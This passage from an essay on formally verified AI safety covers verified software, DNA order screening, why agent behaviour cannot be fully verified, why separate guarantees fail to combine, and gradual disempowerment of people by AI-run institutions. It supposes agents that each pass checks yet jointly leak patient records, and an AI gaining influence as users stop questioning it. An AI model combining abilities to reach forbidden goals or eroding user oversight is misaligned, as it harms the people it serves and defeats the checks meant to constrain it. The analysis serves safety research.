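They also have to trust each other. With the payoffs in the first table, restraint is the better choice only if the rival is at least 57% likely to choose it too. With ten rivals, each independently 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all ten would is only 60%. Dalrymple's August 2024 version included plans for joint workshops and working groups with other countries, and for a platform where developers could check certificates from one another's AI systems. A certificate can show that a system meets a specification,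 but not that its owner has no other system running elsewhere.

### Resilience without an agreement

In May 2026, with timely international agreement looking less likely, Ammann turned to societal resilience. This approach largely avoids the problem of trust, because a water company with a verified firewall is better protected whatever other companies do. Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what engineers and governments believe is achievable, which could make an agreement easier later.

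The case for resilience begins with software. Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, while AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. AI can help defenders find bugs, but attackers can use the same tools to find them first. Ammann argues that proofs favour the defender much more clearly, because a proof that a program has no exploitable bugs of a given kind gives an attacker nothing to use.

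Proving a narrow guarantee about a program doesn't require a model of society, but estimating how much safer the guarantee makes society requires some social knowledge. Suppose a utility verifies 19 of its 20 internet-facing programs. That removes 95% of the programs from an attacker's list, but an attacker who tries all 20 will still find the unverified one. The utility needs at least a rough idea of how attackers will respond in order to decide what to protect next.

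Resilience against disease could begin with screening, in which companies that make DNA to order for laboratories check each order before making it. Ammann has described a larger system around the earlier check for proteins that help a virus enter cells. Researchers would prepare antibodies in advance against the proteins this check flags, and companies would refuse to make a sequence if no antibody could neutralise its protein. Monitoring stations would look for the same threats in mixed samples of genetic material. Ammann grants that this is beyond current abilities.

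Checking each sequence requires a great deal of biology but no model of society, because a protein binds to a cell in the same way whatever people believe. The rest of the system depends on people. Every supplier has to screen, because a malicious buyer needs only one that doesn't. Governments can require screening and inspect suppliers to confirm they do it. During an outbreak, people also have to come forward and accept treatment, which inspections can't ensure.

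### How much AI work guarantees could cover

People already use general-purpose AI without any gatekeeper. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, note that agents write and run code, browse the web and send messages, mostly without direct supervision. How much this matters depends on what fraction of economically valuable work could qualify for guarantees, a question the critics raised earlier.

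More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), they use it mostly for practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* cites a 2025 study in which practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and writing and information-seeking about 24% each. In more than half of the messages, therefore, users asked for guidance or information, and a gatekeeper could not check the answers without a model of the people reading them.

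But the number of messages is a poor measure of economic value. One message may ask for a recipe, while another sets an agent to work on software for a day. OpenAI finds that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task at work as elsewhere. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates the technical work best suited to proofs. The figures suggest that guarantees would miss most chatbot conversations, but they don't show what share of AI's economic value would qualify.

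A general-purpose agent can also produce verified work even if the agent itself is not behind a gatekeeper. If it writes a program together with a proof, a small checker can confirm the proof, whatever else the agent can do. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on tasks that use ARIA's tools, which would make such proofs more common. The proofs would protect people who use the programs, but not people who receive the agent's emails.

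Guaranteeing the agent's whole behaviour is much harder. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent that runs a program, waits for it to finish and then does something dangerous. To predict whether the agent will do the dangerous thing, a verifier has to know whether the program ever finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can always find the answer, but doing so can take impractically long.

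Gatekeepers can still reject every agent that comes without a proof of safety, including many harmless ones. Engineers could accept that for a valve controller, which they can design to be easy to verify, but users would be less likely to accept it for an assistant they expect to do almost anything on a computer.

### Why separate guarantees may not combine

Systems that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose one hospital assistant can read patients' records but can't send anything outside, and another can send emails but can't read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but they can do it together if they can exchange messages. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents can reach a forbidden goal by combining their abilities, even when neither can reach it alone. Building each agent more carefully does not solve this problem, but an engineer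 who knows that the two assistants are connected can still check them as a pair.

People and markets also connect systems that engineers built separately. Suppose six lenders each use an AI with a proof that repayments on its loans never exceed 10% of a borrower's income. Someone who borrows from all six can owe 60% of their income in repayments, even though every proof is correct and the AIs are connected only through the borrower.

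Combining proofs, as with the drug supply chain and hospital admissions earlier, requires showing that each system's guarantees make the others' assumptions true. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose ten hospitals buy a medicine from a wholesaler that can supply 50,000 packs a week. Each normally orders 4,000, but its AI may order up to 8,000. Each hospital's verifier assumes that the other nine will order the normal amount, so it concludes that the total can't exceed 44,000 and there will be no shortage. But if all ten AIs react to the same flu warning by ordering 8,000 packs, the total is 80,000 and the wholesaler runs short.

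Let $c_i$ be the most that hospital $i$ guarantees to order, and $S$ the wholesaler's supply. The ten proofs combine if

$$\sum_i c_i \le S.$$

If each hospital can order at most 5,000 packs, their combined orders can't exceed the supply, and nobody has to predict how a hospital will react to a flu warning. But a hospital with a serious outbreak can't get 8,000 packs even if the others need very few. The hospitals could share unused allowances, but the proof would then also have to cover the system that tracks them.

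Sometimes each guarantee depends on the others, as when every hospital promises to keep to its limit as long as the others keep to theirs. Such promises can still be combined if each hospital's promise for today depends only on what the others did up to yesterday. If all the hospitals start within their limits, none can be the first to exceed its limit, so they all stay within them.

These limits fail if an eleventh hospital buys from the same wholesaler without one. The lenders would similarly need a shared register of debts, which would still miss a loan from a relative. Limits are even harder to find when the systems affect beliefs, because there is no obvious quantity to divide between them, as there was with the 50,000 packs. Ten news assistants might each guarantee an accurate summary, but they could still start a run on a weak bank if they all led with the same story about it.

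Participants in ARIA's December 2023 workshop raised the general problem of whether proofs about the components of a system could yield a proof about the whole. The reading list in Ammann's thesis includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining Lyapunov functions through assume-guarantee reasoning. This approach could help with connected physical systems, such as neighbouring power grids, but someone would still have to supply the limits on what people do.

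If no proof covers the combined systems, developers can test them together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents in a controlled environment for many rounds, because failures may take time to build up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also advises testing how agents interact, even if each has passed its own evaluation. Such testing is sensible, but it would have to include real people or a good simulation of them.

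Guaranteeing each answer separately can also fail to keep a user safe over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) warns that checking single answers misses the influence an AI gains as its user stops questioning it. Suppose one answer in a hundred is harmful if followed. If the user catches 90% of these at first but only 10% a year later, the share of answers that do harm rises from one in a thousand to nine in a thousand, even though the AI's answers are no worse.

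### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their institutions without any AI violating its specification. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because these institutions need them. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI takes over people's work, companies and states can prosper while giving less weight to what people want.

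Suppose a country's tax office, courts and welfare agency each adopt an AI with a proof that it applies the law correctly. Twenty years later, every guarantee still holds, but most tax revenue comes from AI companies, few officials remain who could refuse an order, and a strike would put little pressure on the government. People can still vote, but they have fewer ways to make a government respect the result. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would help with poverty but make people more dependent on the state.

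Narrow guarantees could speed this up. Ammann, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, hopes that verified AI will work in areas that now need human oversight at every step. That could make a hospital cheaper and safer, but it also removes people whose cooperation the hospital used to need. Ammann acknowledges this danger in a thesis that leaves open the research problem of how to adopt the technology without losing the channels through which people keep institutions aligned with their interests.

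A specification against disempowerment would need a measure of people's influence and a model of how each new AI system changes it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A government could use these figures as a warning without being able to forecast them, much as a runtime monitor works without predicting why its model will fail. The government would still have to decide how much change to allow.

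Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance, describing changes that reinforce one another but few reactions that slow them down. People who expect to lose their influence may organise, strike or elect a government that limits AI, and the resulting conflict could change the course of events well before the final stage. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. History is a weaker guide to whether resistance would still work at a late stage, because past governments always needed people's labour. Serious social conflict would itself be a harm that narrow guarantees do not cover.

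### Buying time

Defenders of narrow guarantees can accept most of these objections. Ammann has argued for a mix of safety methods that would be useful no matter when AI progress becomes dangerous. If critical infrastructure is harder to attack, society has a better chance of staying stable while people work on problems that proofs can't solve. Kulveit and colleagues similarly think limits on AI's influence will mostly be stopgaps, but possibly important ones.

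How much time this gains depends on what else changes. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% from cyberattacks, 1% from engineered diseases and 1% from social causes. The risk over ten years is then about 26%. If verified software and DNA screening prevent 90% of the cyber and disease catastrophes, the yearly risk falls from 3% to 1.2% and the ten-year risk to about 11%. That would be a large benefit, even though most of the remaining risk is social.

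But if institutions hand more decisions to AI because it comes with guarantees, the social risk could grow. If it rose to 3% a year, the ten-year risk would be about 28%, slightly higher than with no protection. A government could reduce this risk by adopting verified firewalls and DNA screening while keeping people in charge of courts and welfare decisions, since using those protections doesn't require automating such decisions.
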